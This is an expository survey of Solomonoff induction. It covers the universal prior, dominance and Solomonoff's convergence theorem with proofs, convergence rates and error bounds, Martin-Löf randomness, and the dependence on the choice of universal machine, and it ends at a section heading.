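# Open problems in Solomonoff induction: convergence rates, relativisation and agents that act

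## What is Solomonoff induction, and what has been proved about it?

Solomonoff induction is a method for predicting how a sequence of symbols will continue when the predictor has no information about the process behind it. It averages the forecasts of every explanation that a computer program can express, giving more weight to shorter programs. Ray Solomonoff proposed it in 1964. In 1978 he proved its central theorem, which states that the forecasts converge to the true probabilities whenever a computable process generates the data. No computer can carry out the method exactly, so theorists treat it as an ideal against which to compare learning methods that computers can run.

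The method combines two old maxims. Epicurus held that one should keep every explanation consistent with the observations, and Occam's razor is the advice to prefer the simplest. Solomonoff kept all the consistent explanations and gave simpler ones more weight.

### A mixture small enough to work out by hand

Suppose a source emits zeros and ones, and we consider only three hypotheses about it: it tosses a fair coin, it emits only ones, or it alternates between one and zero, starting with one. The fair-coin hypothesis starts with a weight of 1/2 and the other two with 1/4 each. The source then emits 1111.

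| Hypothesis | Weight | Probability of 1111 | Weight × probability | The same product for 11111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/16 | 1/32 | 1/64 |
| All ones | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Alternating | 1/4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixture (sum) | | | 9/32 | 17/64 |

The probability of a fifth 1 is 17/64 divided by 9/32, which is 17/18. Updating the weights by Bayes' rule gives the same number. After 1111 the weights are 1/9 for the coin, 8/9 for all ones and 0 for alternation, and 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 1/2 = 17/18. The five forecasts for a 1 were 3/4, 1/2, 5/6, 9/10 and 17/18. The forecast dips at the second step because the alternating source would have emitted a 0 there.

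The method works for any countable list of hypotheses. Let ν(x) be the probability, under hypothesis ν, that the sequence begins with the string x, and let w_ν be the weight of ν. The mixture is ξ(x) = Σ w_ν ν(x), and the probability it gives to a as the next symbol after x is ξ(xa)/ξ(x).

A short list of hypotheses may leave out the true one. If the source repeats 110 forever, the second symbol rules out alternation and the third rules out all ones. Only the fair-coin hypothesis remains, so the forecast stays at 1/2 however clear the pattern becomes.

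### Every computable hypothesis at once

The remedy is a longer list of hypotheses, ideally one that includes every hypothesis a program can compute. But no algorithm can learn to predict every computable sequence, as the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed in 1963 while criticising Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff induction* (2026) gives a short version of the argument. For any predictor that is itself an algorithm, a program can compute the predictor's forecast at each step, find a symbol to which it gives a probability of at most 1/2, and output that symbol next. The resulting sequence is computable, but the predictor never converges on it.

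Solomonoff got around this by keeping universality and giving up some computability, an approach that Leonid Levin made rigorous around 1970. Stating how much he gave up requires three definitions. A function is *computable* if an algorithm can calculate its value to any desired precision and then stop. It is *lower semicomputable* if an algorithm can produce rising estimates that approach the value, without indicating how close they are. It is *limit-computable* if the estimates approach the value but may move both up and down. Older papers write "enumerable" for lower semicomputable and "approximable" for limit-computable.

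The second concession is to allow semimeasures as well as probability measures. A probability measure μ gives the empty string probability 1 and divides the probability of each string exactly between its continuations, so that μ(x) = μ(x0) + μ(x1). A *semimeasure* ν need only give the empty string at most 1 and satisfy ν(x) ≥ ν(x0) + ν(x1), so the continuations of a string may have less total probability than the string itself. The weaker condition helps because, as Levin showed, an algorithm can enumerate all the lower semicomputable semimeasures, with repetitions, whereas no algorithm can enumerate exactly the computable measures.

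The weights require a measure of simplicity. The *prefix complexity* K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest self-delimiting program that prints x on a fixed universal machine. A universal machine can simulate every other machine, and a program is self-delimiting if the machine can detect where it ends without a marker. K is very small for a string of a million ones and almost certainly close to a million for the results of a million coin tosses. For a semimeasure ν, K(ν) is the length of the shortest program that identifies ν in Levin's list. Changing the universal machine changes K by at most a constant, which can be large.

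### Two definitions of the universal prior

The universal prior M comes from feeding a universal machine with fair coin flips in place of a program. The machine must be monotone, which means that it reads its input and writes its output one bit at a time and cannot erase what it has written. M(x) is the probability that the output begins with x. Any particular program p of ℓ(p) bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ(p)), so

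M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs for x. These are the programs that make the machine print x, perhaps with more after it, and that have no shorter initial piece which already does so. A program ten bits shorter than another counts for 1,024 times as much.

M is lower semicomputable because one can approximate M(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−ℓ(p)) to a running total whenever a program p prints x. The total only rises, but one can never rule out that some slow program will print x later.

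The other definition is the three-line table above with all of Levin's list in it:

ξ(x) = Σ 2^(−K(ν)) ν(x).

The two are the same function up to a constant factor, as the computer scientist Marcus Hutter explains in *On the Existence and Convergence of Computable Universal Priors* (2003), summarising the work of Solomonoff and Levin. Sterkenburg reports a stronger result, that the set of priors that arise from coin flips on all the universal machines is identical to the set of mixtures that arise from all computable choices of weights.

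M is only a semimeasure because programs can fall silent. Some print x and stop. Others print x and then compute for ever without writing another symbol. Their coin flips contribute to M(x) but to neither M(x0) nor M(x1), which is why M(x0) + M(x1) < M(x). Solomonoff's remedy was to rescale at every step, starting from 1 for the empty string:

M_norm(xa) = M_norm(x) · M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)).

If M assigns probability 0.6 to the next symbol being 1 and 0.3 to it being 0, leaving 0.1 unassigned, M_norm assigns 2/3 and 1/3.

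M_norm is a true probability measure and is nowhere smaller than M, but it is only limit-computable. The formula divides by a quantity whose estimates keep rising, so the estimates of the quotient can fall as well as rise. M's own forecasts, M(xa)/M(x), are also only limit-computable, and Sterkenburg proves by contradiction that they are not lower semicomputable. If they were, one could build a computable sequence by writing ones until the rising estimate for another 1 passes 1/2, then writing a 0 and starting again. M would give the wrong symbol a probability above 1/2 infinitely often on this sequence, which contradicts the convergence theorem.

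Sterkenburg therefore questions what the construction has gained. If no algorithm can compute the forecasts anyway, one could mix over the computable measures alone. That mixture is a proper probability measure, and its underlying assumption, that a computable measure generates the data, is easier to make sense of. The objection is fair for prediction, but M still has the advantage that an algorithm can approximate its values from below, though not its forecasts. The theory of random sequences depends on this property.

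### Dominance

The proof of convergence uses only one property of M. A sum of positive terms is at least as large as each of its terms, so for every lower semicomputable semimeasure ν and every string x,

M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(ν)) · ν(x),

with a constant c > 0 that depends on neither ν nor x. In the toy example, the mixture never falls below 1/4 of the probability that the all-ones hypothesis gives. In terms of logarithms, the loss −log₂ M(x) exceeds −log₂ ν(x) by at most K(ν) bits plus a constant. This holds on every sequence, with no assumption about where the sequence came from.

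Hutter worked out which classes of functions can contain a dominating member. No computable semimeasure dominates all computable measures, and no limit-computable semimeasure dominates all limit-computable measures. The lower semicomputable semimeasures lie between these two cases and contain a member, M, that dominates the whole class. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) proves that some other members also dominate it but are not equivalent to any universal mixture.

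### The convergence theorem and its proof

Let μ be the true source, a computable probability measure, and write h for the symbols that precede step t. Solomonoff's theorem bounds the expected squared error of M's forecasts, summed over all time:

Σ E (M(0 | h) − μ(0 | h))² ≤ ½ ln 2 · K(μ) + constant.

The sum runs over all t ≥ 1, and E is the average over histories h drawn from μ. The proof below follows the simplified proof for general mixtures in Hutter's *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences*.

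Start with the relative entropy between μ and M over the first n symbols. This is D_n = E ln(μ(x)/M(x)), where x is the string of those n symbols. Dominance, with μ in the place of ν, caps the ratio μ(x)/M(x) at 2^(K(μ))/c for every x. Therefore

D_n ≤ K(μ) ln 2 + ln(1/c).

The right-hand side does not contain n, so the same cap applies to ten symbols and to ten billion.

The chain rule then splits D_n over the time steps. The probability of a string is the product of the conditional probabilities of its symbols, and the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The result is D_n = E d_1 + E d_2 + … + E d_n, where

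d_t = Σ μ(a | h) ln( μ(a | h) / M(a | h) )

is the relative entropy between the two forecasts at step t, with the sum over a = 0 and a = 1.

Pinsker's inequality turns relative entropy into squared error. For two outcomes, and for any y and z between 0 and 1, it reads

2(y − z)² ≤ y ln(y/z) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − z)).

To see why, fix y and let z vary. The right side minus the left has derivative (z − y)(1/(z(1 − z)) − 4) with respect to z. Since z(1 − z) is at most 1/4, the derivative is never positive when z < y and never negative when z > y. The difference is therefore smallest at z = y, where both sides are zero. Now let y = μ(0 | h) and z = M(0 | h). Because M is a semimeasure, M(1 | h) may be less than 1 − z, but that only makes d_t larger. So twice the squared error at step t is at most d_t.

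Summing over the steps shows that twice the expected total of squared errors is at most D_n, and hence at most K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. Dividing by 2 and letting n go to infinity gives the theorem. A sum of non-negative terms with a finite expectation is finite with probability one, so its terms must tend to zero. Therefore M(0 | h) − μ(0 | h) tends to 0 with μ-probability one, and the same argument works for the symbol 1.

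In the toy mixture, the all-ones source has weight 1/4, so the bound on the sum of squared errors is ½ ln 4, or about 0.69. The actual errors on an endless run of ones are 1/4, 1/2, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on, and their squares add up to about 0.35, which is within the bound. For a source that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the bound on the sum over the infinite future is about 347 plus the constant. The theorem does not specify when those errors occur.

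A single prior can converge to every computable source because different sources produce different typical sequences, so the history carries information about which source produced it.

### When the predictor only approximates the mixture

Any predictor that people can build will differ from the ideal one, and the guarantee is sensitive to the difference. In *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, Li and Teng (2026) studied a predictor ρ whose relative entropy from a universal mixture over computable measures is at most η bits, measured on sequences that the mixture generates. They proved that its total squared error on a source μ is at most of the order of K(μ) + η · 2^(K(μ)), and that the second term is unavoidable for infinitely many sources.

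The proof of the negative result uses a source μ that emits one fixed sequence, and an opening stretch of that sequence to which the mixture gives a tiny probability q. Let ρ copy the mixture everywhere except after that opening, where it guesses 50:50 for the next N symbols. Because the mixture rarely generates the opening, the relative entropy between the mixture and ρ is at most qN bits. But μ always produces the opening, so ρ then makes N useless forecasts in a row. With q near 2^(−K(μ)), even a small approximation gap η allows an enormous N. For a 100-bit source, a gap of 2^(−50) bits allows a total error of order 2^50.

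When Li and Teng averaged over sources according to their prior weights, the excess error was much smaller, only of the order of η. An approximation can therefore do well on average and still fail completely on one complicated source. Li and Teng suggest that this helps to explain why language models can have strong benchmark averages but poor results on rare tasks, since the models' training objective favours a Bayesian mixture of the same general kind.

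### Probability one and the single sequence

Convergence with μ-probability one is a property of the whole set of sequences that μ can generate. Under a fair coin, each infinite sequence has probability zero, so removing any countable collection of sequences from the set on which M converges would leave a set that still has probability one. The theorem therefore doesn't establish whether M converges on a particular infinite sequence of coin tosses. It does establish convergence on a particular sequence if the source emits that sequence with certainty, because the sequence then has probability one.

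A question about single sequences needs a definition of which ones are typical of μ. Per Martin-Löf supplied the standard one in 1966: a sequence is *Martin-Löf random* for μ if it passes every effective statistical test, such as the law of large numbers. Levin later found an equivalent condition in terms of M. A sequence is μ-random exactly when there is a constant C such that

M(x) ≤ C · μ(x) for every initial segment x of the sequence.

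M(x)/μ(x) can be thought of as the fortune of a gambler who starts with at most one unit and bets against μ at odds that are fair if μ is true. M corresponds to a blend of all effective betting strategies. If the sequence has a regularity that μ does not account for, some strategy in the blend exploits it and the fortune grows without bound. For example, if every symbol is a one, the fair coin gives the first n symbols probability 2^(−n) while M stays above a fixed positive number, so the ratio grows at least in proportion to 2^n and the sequence is not random with respect to the fair coin.

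*On Semimeasures Predicting Martin-Löf Random Sequences* (Hutter and Muchnik, 2007) defines a sequence's *randomness deficiency* as the logarithm of the largest value of M/μ along the sequence. This measures, in bits, the strongest evidence against μ at any point in the sequence, and it is finite exactly when the sequence is μ-random. Under μ, the probability of a deficiency above k bits is at most 2^(−k), so a sequence drawn from μ is μ-random with probability one.

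The set of μ-random sequences and the set of sequences on which M converges both have probability one, but they need not be the same set. M can be used to define the μ-random sequences as those along which M/μ stays below some constant. Dominance also keeps M/μ above a positive constant, but the ratio can still oscillate forever between the two, so these bounds don't guarantee that the forecasts converge on every μ-random sequence.

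### Where the open problems come from

A standard textbook by Ming Li and Paul Vitányi stated that M converges on every μ-random sequence. Hutter (2003), in *An Open Problem Regarding the Convergence of Universal A Priori Probability*, pointed out that the proof assumed without argument that a bounded M/μ must have a limit. He declared the question open and offered 128 euros for a solution.

Six years later, *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (Hutter, 2009) gave a longer list of the field's unsolved questions. One concerns a sequence in which every even-numbered bit copies the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits form an incomputable sequence. Hutter did not know whether M would learn to predict the copies, as a child soon would. He also asked whether some universal machines are more natural than others, and whether M's occasional poor forecasts are a side effect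 of its missing probability or would persist in M_norm. Research on the copied bits continues, for example in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification* (2026).

Other questions on the list arise from the two assumptions of the convergence theorem. One is that the source is computable. Without this assumption there is no finite K(μ), so dominance does not apply. Sterkenburg says it is hard to evaluate the view that nature produces only computably generated data. He cites the statistician Mark Schervish's remark that, as far as Schervish knows, nature is not subject to the computational limits of statisticians.

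The theorem also assumes that the predictor does not influence what it observes. In Hutter's examples, taking an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, but the wrong treatment may kill a patient and a bad move may lose a game of chess. The second half of his list is about AIXI, an agent that uses a version of M to choose the actions with the highest expected reward, so its choices affect the data it learns from.

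## How fast do the predictions converge?

Sterkenburg derives convergence from a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962, but this derivation doesn't show how fast the predictions converge. Solomonoff's own proof gives more information because it bounds the total error over all time, and one can put numbers into the bound.

If a source μ has K(μ) = 100 bits, the expected sum of M's squared errors is at most ½ ln 2 × 100, or about 35, ignoring an additive constant that depends on the universal machine. Each error above 0.1 adds more than 0.01 to the sum, so the expected number of such errors is at most about 3,500 over an infinite sequence.

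The bound is better for a source that emits one fixed sequence. Dominance limits M's total logarithmic loss on that sequence to 100 bits. Each time M gives the correct symbol a probability of 0.9 or less, it loses at least −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.152 bits, so this happens fewer than 658 times. The limit applies to the actual number of times, not just the expected number, because the source can produce only one sequence.

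| Size of error | Expected number of larger errors, any 100-bit source | Number of larger errors, 100-bit source with one fixed sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | at most 139 | at most 100 |
| 0.1 | at most 3,466 | at most 658 |
| 0.01 | at most 346,574 | at most 6,897 |

No other method could do much better overall. There are 2^100 sequences that begin with an arbitrary block of 100 bits and continue with zeros for ever. Each has a complexity of not much more than 100 bits, and any predictor loses at least 100 bits on them on average. *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (2007) uses a similar counting argument to show that most sources force a number of errors proportional to their complexity.

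### The chance of a much worse run

An expected total of 35 could in principle conceal a small chance of an enormous total. Hutter and Muchnik excluded this with a bound on a different measure of error, the Hellinger distance between the two forecasts at step t:

h_t = Σ (√M(a | h) − √μ(a | h))²,

where the sum runs over the possible next symbols a. Let w be the dominance constant of μ, so that M(x) ≥ w·μ(x) for every x. For a 100-bit source, w is about 2^(−100). Their result is

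E exp(½ Σ h_t) ≤ 1/√w.

The proof invents a third forecaster R, halfway between μ and M. At each step R gives symbol a the probability √(μ(a | h)·M(a | h)) / N_t, where N_t is whatever number makes R's probabilities sum to one. Multiplying out the square in the definition of h_t shows that N_t ≤ 1 − h_t/2, which is at most exp(−h_t/2). Now multiply R's forecasts along a string x:

R(x) ≥ √(μ(x)·M(x)) · exp(½ Σ h_t) ≥ √w · μ(x) · exp(½ Σ h_t).

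The second inequality follows from dominance. Summing over all strings of a given length gives 1 on the left and √w times the expectation on the right, which proves the result.

Since the exponential has a bounded expectation, Markov's inequality makes large totals exponentially unlikely:

P( Σ h_t ≥ ln(1/w) + c ) ≤ e^(−c/2).

For the 100-bit source, ln(1/w) is about 69. The probability that the Hellinger sum reaches 89 is at most e^(−10), or about one in 22,000, whereas the bound on the expectation alone gives only 78%. The same inequality also limits the number of errors above 0.1. For M_norm, each such error makes h_t larger than 0.01, so the chance of more than about 8,900 of them is also below one in 22,000. Hutter and Muchnik add that the factor ½ in the exponent is the best possible, because with any larger factor the expectation is infinite for some computable source.

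### A total without a date

None of these bounds determines when the errors happen. M could make its 3,500 errors in the first hour or spread them over a billion years.

For some narrow classes of source, the prediction error at a given step can be bounded. If the data are tosses of a coin with a fixed unknown bias, every toss gives information about the same number. A mixture over the possible biases, with simpler ones weighted more heavily, then has an expected Hellinger distance at step n of at most the order of K(bias)/n, according to *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*. But a computable source in general may change its behaviour at any step. For example, a source that emits ones until step t and then zeros can be described in about K(t) bits. If t is a power tower of a thousand twos, K(t) is tiny, yet the data before step t are identical to those from a source that emits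 ones for ever.

M has to reserve some probability for every such change, and this gives a lower bound on its error. Let x be any string of t − 1 symbols, and let ν_t be the semimeasure that copies M for t − 1 steps, chooses the next symbol by a fair coin toss and then stops. Describing ν_t requires little more than the number t, so K(ν_t) is at most K(t) plus a constant. By dominance, M(xa) is at least a constant times 2^(−K(t)) · ½ M(x). Dividing by M(x) gives

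M(a | x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(t)),

for both symbols a, every string x and a constant c that depends on neither. In particular, if the data follow a computable sequence, the probability of the wrong symbol at step t is at least c · 2^(−K(t)). The published proof does the same thing with programs: it takes each program that prints x, and puts in front of it a short instruction to interrupt the output at step t and print a instead.

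On a computable sequence, the bound is tight up to a constant factor. The strings that match the sequence for t − 1 steps and then differ at step t are mutually exclusive for different t, so their probabilities under M sum to at most 1. Because the sequence is computable, an algorithm can approximate these probabilities from below. Any list of numbers with these two properties has a t-th term of at most a constant times 2^(−K(t)). So on an endless run of ones, M's probability of a zero at step t equals 2^(−K(t)) up to constant factors.

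The error curve is uneven because 2^(−K(t)) is at most 1/t for most t but jumps whenever t has a short description. For example, M assigns a higher probability to the run breaking on day 2^20 (1,048,576) than on an ordinary day nearby. The paper remarks that this "pours water on the mills of prophets" but is not completely absurd, since people did expect software to fail on 1 January 2000. If the exact starting date is unknown, averaging over the possible dates smooths out the jumps.

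The jumps also mean that no computable function of m bounds the last step at which M's error on the run of ones exceeds 2^(−m). Let f be any computable function, however fast it grows. An algorithm can calculate f(m) from m, so K(f(m)) is at most about 2 log₂ m plus a constant. For large m this is far below m, so the error at step f(m) is still above 2^(−m). The last such step therefore comes later than f(m) for all large enough m. The total number of such steps, however, is at most of order 2^m.

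Andreev (2017), in *Busy beavers and Kolmogorov complexity*, studied the function involved, the largest N with K(N) ≤ n. It belongs to the same family as the "busy beaver" numbers, the most that a halting machine of a given size can print. He also studied the point beyond which the remaining terms 2^(−K(t)) sum to less than 2^(−n). Both functions outgrow every computable function.

The second quantity bears on the old question of whether the sun will always rise. Laplace's rule, applied to 5,000 years of sunrises, gives a probability of 1 in 1,826,215 that the sun fails to rise tomorrow, but it also gives probability zero to the hypothesis that the sun never fails. Under M, by contrast, the probability that the sun ever fails after N sunrises is of the order of the sum of 2^(−K(t)) over t > N. This tends to zero, so M's probability that the sun will always rise tends to one, but more slowly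 than any computable rate.

No universal predictor can have both a bound like Solomonoff's and a computable guarantee of when its error will become small and stay small. Suppose that some predictor loses at most K(μ) bits plus a constant on every computable sequence, and that on a run of ones its error stays below 2^(−m) from step f(m) onwards, with f computable. If the sequence instead switches from ones to zeros at step f(m), the predictor loses more than m bits at that step alone. But this sequence has a complexity of at most about 2 log₂ m bits, so for large m the loss contradicts the bound.

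### Does normalising remove the slow errors?

Hutter observed in 2009 that M's missing probability makes the 2^(−K(t)) lower bound easy to prove. He conjectured that a similar bound holds even for M_norm, which has no missing probability.

For computable sequences a short argument settles the matter. The two forecasts differ only in the denominator, and M_norm's is smaller for every x, as *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011) notes. Normalising can therefore only raise the conditional probability of each symbol, including the wrong one:

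M_norm(a | x) = M(xa) / (M(x0) + M(x1)) ≥ M(xa) / M(x) ≥ c · 2^(−K(t)).

So Hutter's conjecture is true here, with the same constant. The derivation above does not use the missing probability. The interrupting semimeasure ν_t stops only after it has assigned its probability to a definite symbol at step t.

For a stochastic source there is no "wrong" symbol, so the error is the gap between M's forecast and μ's. Some of the programs that contribute to M copy another program's output for t − 1 symbols and then print nothing more. They account for at least a constant times 2^(−K(t)) of M(x), so M's forecasts for the two symbols sum to less than one by at least that much. Since μ's forecasts sum to exactly one, M's forecast must be too low for at least one symbol, whatever the source is. This argument gives no lower bound on the error of M_norm, because normalising removes the shortfall. M_norm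 still gives each symbol a probability of at least c · 2^(−K(t)), but if μ is a fair coin, that doesn't constrain a forecast near ½. Programs that interrupt the coin tossing at step t to print a 1 raise the forecast for 1, but programs that interrupt it to print a 0 lower that forecast, and the two effects might nearly cancel.

A bound still holds for sources that are almost deterministic. Hutter and Muchnik consider a source that emits a 1 at step t with probability ½ t^(−3) and otherwise a 0. It emits only zeros with probability 0.45. Since K(t) is at most about 2 log₂ t, M's probability for a 1 after only zeros is at least of order t^(−2), so the ratio of M's probability to the true one grows at least in proportion to t. The same holds for M_norm. The argument leaves open the part of Hutter's question about whether M_norm must also make errors of order 2^(−K(t)) on sources like the fair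 coin.

### Errors still to come

If the calendar date carries no guarantee, the content of the past may. Someone who has watched a source for a while cares about the errors that remain, and these should be few if the observations already reveal what the source is. Chernov, Hutter and Schmidhuber (2007), in *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors*, proved that after a past x of length l, the expected sum of all future errors is at most

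(K(μ | x) + K(l)) ln 2 + constant.

K(μ | x) is the length of the shortest program that produces μ from the extra input x. The errors can be squared errors or Hellinger distances.

One example is a source that shows the same picture repeatedly. A picture of 512 × 512 pixels in 24-bit colour can take up to 6,291,456 bits to describe, so Solomonoff's bound on the total error runs into the millions, even though anyone who sees the picture once or twice expects it again. After one picture, K(μ | x) is a small constant because "repeat the input" is a short program, so the new bound on all future errors is also a constant. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction (2011)* connects this with the traditional worry that induction assumes a uniform nature. The bound makes no such assumption, but K(μ | x) is small if the future resembles the past and large if it does not.

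The term K(l) comes from the proof, which considers, for each l, a predictor that copies M for l symbols and then switches to a fresh mixture in which each source ν has weight 2^(−K(ν | x)). This predictor's complexity is about K(l), because constructing it requires specifying only l. M therefore dominates it with a factor of about 2^(−K(l)), so the bound again includes the complexity of specifying when something changes.

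This extra loss is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose the source emits l zeros and then ones forever, and the past x is exactly those l zeros. K(μ | x) is a constant, because a program given x can count its zeros and switch to ones after that many. But M assigns a probability of only about 2^(−K(l)) to a 1 at the next step, so it loses about K(l) bits on that step.

Chernov and colleagues thought that this example exploits an accident. A growing past takes every length in turn, so the place where it happens to end says nothing about the source. They defined a variant of conditional complexity, written K_*(μ | x), in which the program has to work out for itself how much of the past to read. With it they proved a second bound on the future errors,

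(K_*(μ | x) + K(d)) ln 2 + constant,

where d is log₂(M(x)/μ(x)) rounded up, the randomness deficiency of the past so far. For a source that repeats a block of n zeros and a one, the first bound is about K(n) after one block, because K(l) is. The second is about K(K(n)), since a program can find n by reading up to the first one. If n is a typical number with 1,000 binary digits, that reduces a bound of about 1,000 bits to perhaps 10 or 20, plus the constant.

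On a μ-random sequence, the second bound stays finite as the past grows, whereas K(l) in the first grows without limit. The remaining error goes to zero with μ-probability one, though neither bound shows this. But for any computable μ that gives every string a positive probability, Chernov and colleagues constructed a computable sequence, far from typical of μ, along which the remaining error is at least about K(l)/3 and so grows without limit. They conjectured that the remaining error vanishes on the μ-random sequences, which is related to the question of whether M converges on all of them.

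### Why the posterior weights do not simplify the bounds

Bayes' rule suggests a more direct way to bound future errors. After the past x, the weight of the true source in the mixture is no longer w_μ but the posterior weight

w_μ(x) = w_μ · μ(x)/M(x).

Dominance still holds with this new weight, so the expected future error is at most ln(1/w_μ(x)). Many properties of K and M also hold when every quantity is replaced by its version given the past, which Hutter calls "posterization". The formula for the prior weight of a source ν, 2^(−K(ν)), is an exception, because the posterior weight is not generally about 2^(−K(ν | x)). If it were, the future error would be at most K(μ | x) ln 2, with no extra term for the length of the past.

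The posterior weight of ν depends on how well ν predicted the past, while K(ν | x) depends on how much the past helps in writing down a program for ν. After a single 0, the source that emits only ones has posterior weight zero, although it is as easy to describe as before. For the source μ that emits l zeros followed by ones, the past can make the source easier to describe without raising its relative weight. After l zeros, μ and the all-zeros source have both predicted everything perfectly, so the ratio of their weights is still about 2^(−K(l)), but K(μ | x) has dropped to a constant because l is the length of x. Using K_* would not repair the first example, but it would repair the second, because a row of zeros with no marked end does not help a program find l.

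Chernov and colleagues got their bounds without relying on the posterior weights. An extra K(l) usually matters little for prediction, but it becomes serious when the complexity appears in an exponent, as it does if feedback is poor. Suppose the repeated picture stays hidden and the predictor learns only whether each guess was right. In the worst case it has to try nearly every possible picture, about 2^(K(μ)) guesses. Seeing the picture once should reduce this to a constant, 2^(K(μ | x)). Adding K(l) to the exponent multiplies the bound by 2^(K(l)), which is at least l for most l.

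For this reason Hutter considered it highly important to rescue the property in some form. He wrote that if it were true, some bounds for AIXI that are too weak for practical use would shrink to the order of 1. He suggested grouping sources that are essentially the same and comparing the weights of the groups. This has some appeal because Levin's list contains every source many times, so the weight of one entry understates the support for the distribution it describes.

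Weights can also be wrong because the predictor learned them in one setting and is used in another. Li and Teng proved a rate for this case in 2026. Suppose a predictor approximates the mixture with weights w to within η bits, and the sources it meets have weights w′, each at most C times the corresponding weight in w. The approximation and the shift then add error at most of the order of log C + C·η. With η = 0.001 and C = 1,000, the two terms are about 10 and 1. With C = 1,000,000, they are about 20 and 1,000, so the approximation term is now the larger one. If w′ puts all its weight on one source μ, C is 1/w_μ and the bound becomes their worst-case result. Li and Teng take this as a reason to add synthetic examples of rare but important tasks to a model's training data, since a larger training weight for those tasks makes C smaller.

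## How much depends on the choice of universal machine?

Every bound so far contains K(μ), the length of the shortest program for the source, which depends on the machine the program is written for. A source that takes 100 bits to describe on one universal machine may take 1,100 on another.

### The invariance theorem and its price

Suppose a universal machine U can imitate a machine V. This means that there is a string q, the translator, such that U does with q followed by p whatever V does with p alone. If p is the shortest program for x on V, then qp is a program for x on U, so

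K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + ℓ(q).

If V is also universal, the same argument works in the other direction with another translator. The complexities of x on two universal machines therefore differ by at most a constant that does not depend on x, a result called the invariance theorem. For this reason, as *The Okinawa Lectures on Entropy* (2026) explain, authors usually drop the label U and write about "the" Kolmogorov complexity.

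For the universal prior, the additive constant becomes a factor. Coin flips produce q with probability 2^(−ℓ(q)), and from then on U behaves like V. Therefore

M_U(x) ≥ 2^(−ℓ(q)) · M_V(x).

A 1,000-bit translator can add ½ ln 2 × 1,000, or about 347, to the bound on the summed squared error. For a source that takes 100 bits to describe on V, the bound rises from about 35 to about 381.

### A machine for every favourite string

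Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives an extreme example of this dependence. Suppose we toss a fair coin a million times and call the result s. On an ordinary universal machine U_nice, s almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself, so its prior probability is about 2^(−1,000,000). Now define a machine U_bad that prints s if the first bit of its input is 0, and otherwise runs U_nice on the remaining bits. U_bad is universal because it can run any U_nice program with a 1 added in front, yet on random input it prints s with probability above 1/2. The same construction works for any finite string.

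However, U_bad does almost no harm to a predictor. It can simulate U_nice with one extra bit, so its prior is always at least half of U_nice's, and the bound on the summed squared error rises by only 0.35. If the data differ from s, the first mismatch permanently rules out s.

A universal machine can add a lot of prediction error if it needs a long prefix to run ordinary programs. Let G be a machine that counts the ones at the start of its input. If it finds k ones and then a zero, with k below 1,000, it prints 1,000,000 + k zeros, followed by ones forever. If it finds 1,000 ones, it runs U_nice on the rest of the input. On an endless run of zeros, G's prior predicts the first million symbols almost perfectly. At each of the next 1,000 steps, it gives a one a probability of at least 1/2, but the next symbol is always a zero. The squared errors at these steps add up to at least 250, so the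 total error from a badly chosen machine can be nearly as large as the bound of 347. Replacing the million with a far larger number would postpone the errors without changing the bound.

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, calls machines of this kind "gruesome", after the philosopher Nelson Goodman's invented word "grue". An emerald is grue if it is green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue, but the hypothesis that all emeralds are grue predicts that the next one will be blue. That hypothesis looks more complicated than the hypothesis that all emeralds are green only in a language that has a basic word for green and none for grue.

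### Three classes of prior, two of them identical

Choosing a machine amounts to choosing prior weights for the hypotheses. Wood, Sunehag and Hutter (2011), in *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors*, made this exact by comparing three definitions of a universal prior:

- A *Solomonoff prior* is the output distribution of a universal monotone machine fed with coin flips. Universal means here that every monotone machine T_i has a codeword that makes the universal machine behave like T_i.
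- A *universal mixture* is a sum Σ w_i ν_i over all lower semicomputable semimeasures. The weights must be positive and lower semicomputable, and sum to at most 1.
- A *dominant semimeasure* is any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others.

The first two classes are the same set of functions, ignoring the value at the empty string. Grouping the machine's programs by codeword turns a Solomonoff prior into a mixture. The programs that start with the codeword of T_i contribute 2^(−length of codeword) times the output distribution of T_i, and these distributions cover all of Levin's list.

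We can turn a mixture into a machine by writing each weight as a sum of powers of 1/2. A hypothesis with weight 5/8, which is 1/2 + 1/8, gets one codeword of length 1 and another of length 3. Because the weights sum to at most 1, we can choose the codewords so that none is the beginning of another. The machine that reads a codeword and then runs the matching T_i has exactly the desired prior. So for any hypothesis, there is a universal machine that gives it 99% of the weight.

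The set of dominant semimeasures strictly contains the set of Solomonoff priors. Because some programs stop producing output, every Solomonoff prior leaves some probability unassigned after every string. Wood and colleagues took a dominant semimeasure δ, set the probability of each first symbol to 1/2, and halved δ on all longer strings. The result is still dominant, with constants half as large, but it leaves no probability unassigned at the first step, so it is not a Solomonoff prior. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* gives the intuition that a machine that always begins by printing a symbol cannot imitate one that never prints anything.

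Textbooks use different classes of universal machine. According to *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (2025), Li and Vitányi define complexity through machines whose shortest programs are at most a constant longer than any other machine's. Rod Downey and Denis Hirschfeldt use machines that imitate all others, a stronger requirement. The convergence theorem holds for both classes because its proof needs only dominance, but on individual random sequences convergence can depend on the version of M. Wood and colleagues left open whether the extra structure of the Solomonoff priors has any benefit for induction.

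### The search for a natural machine

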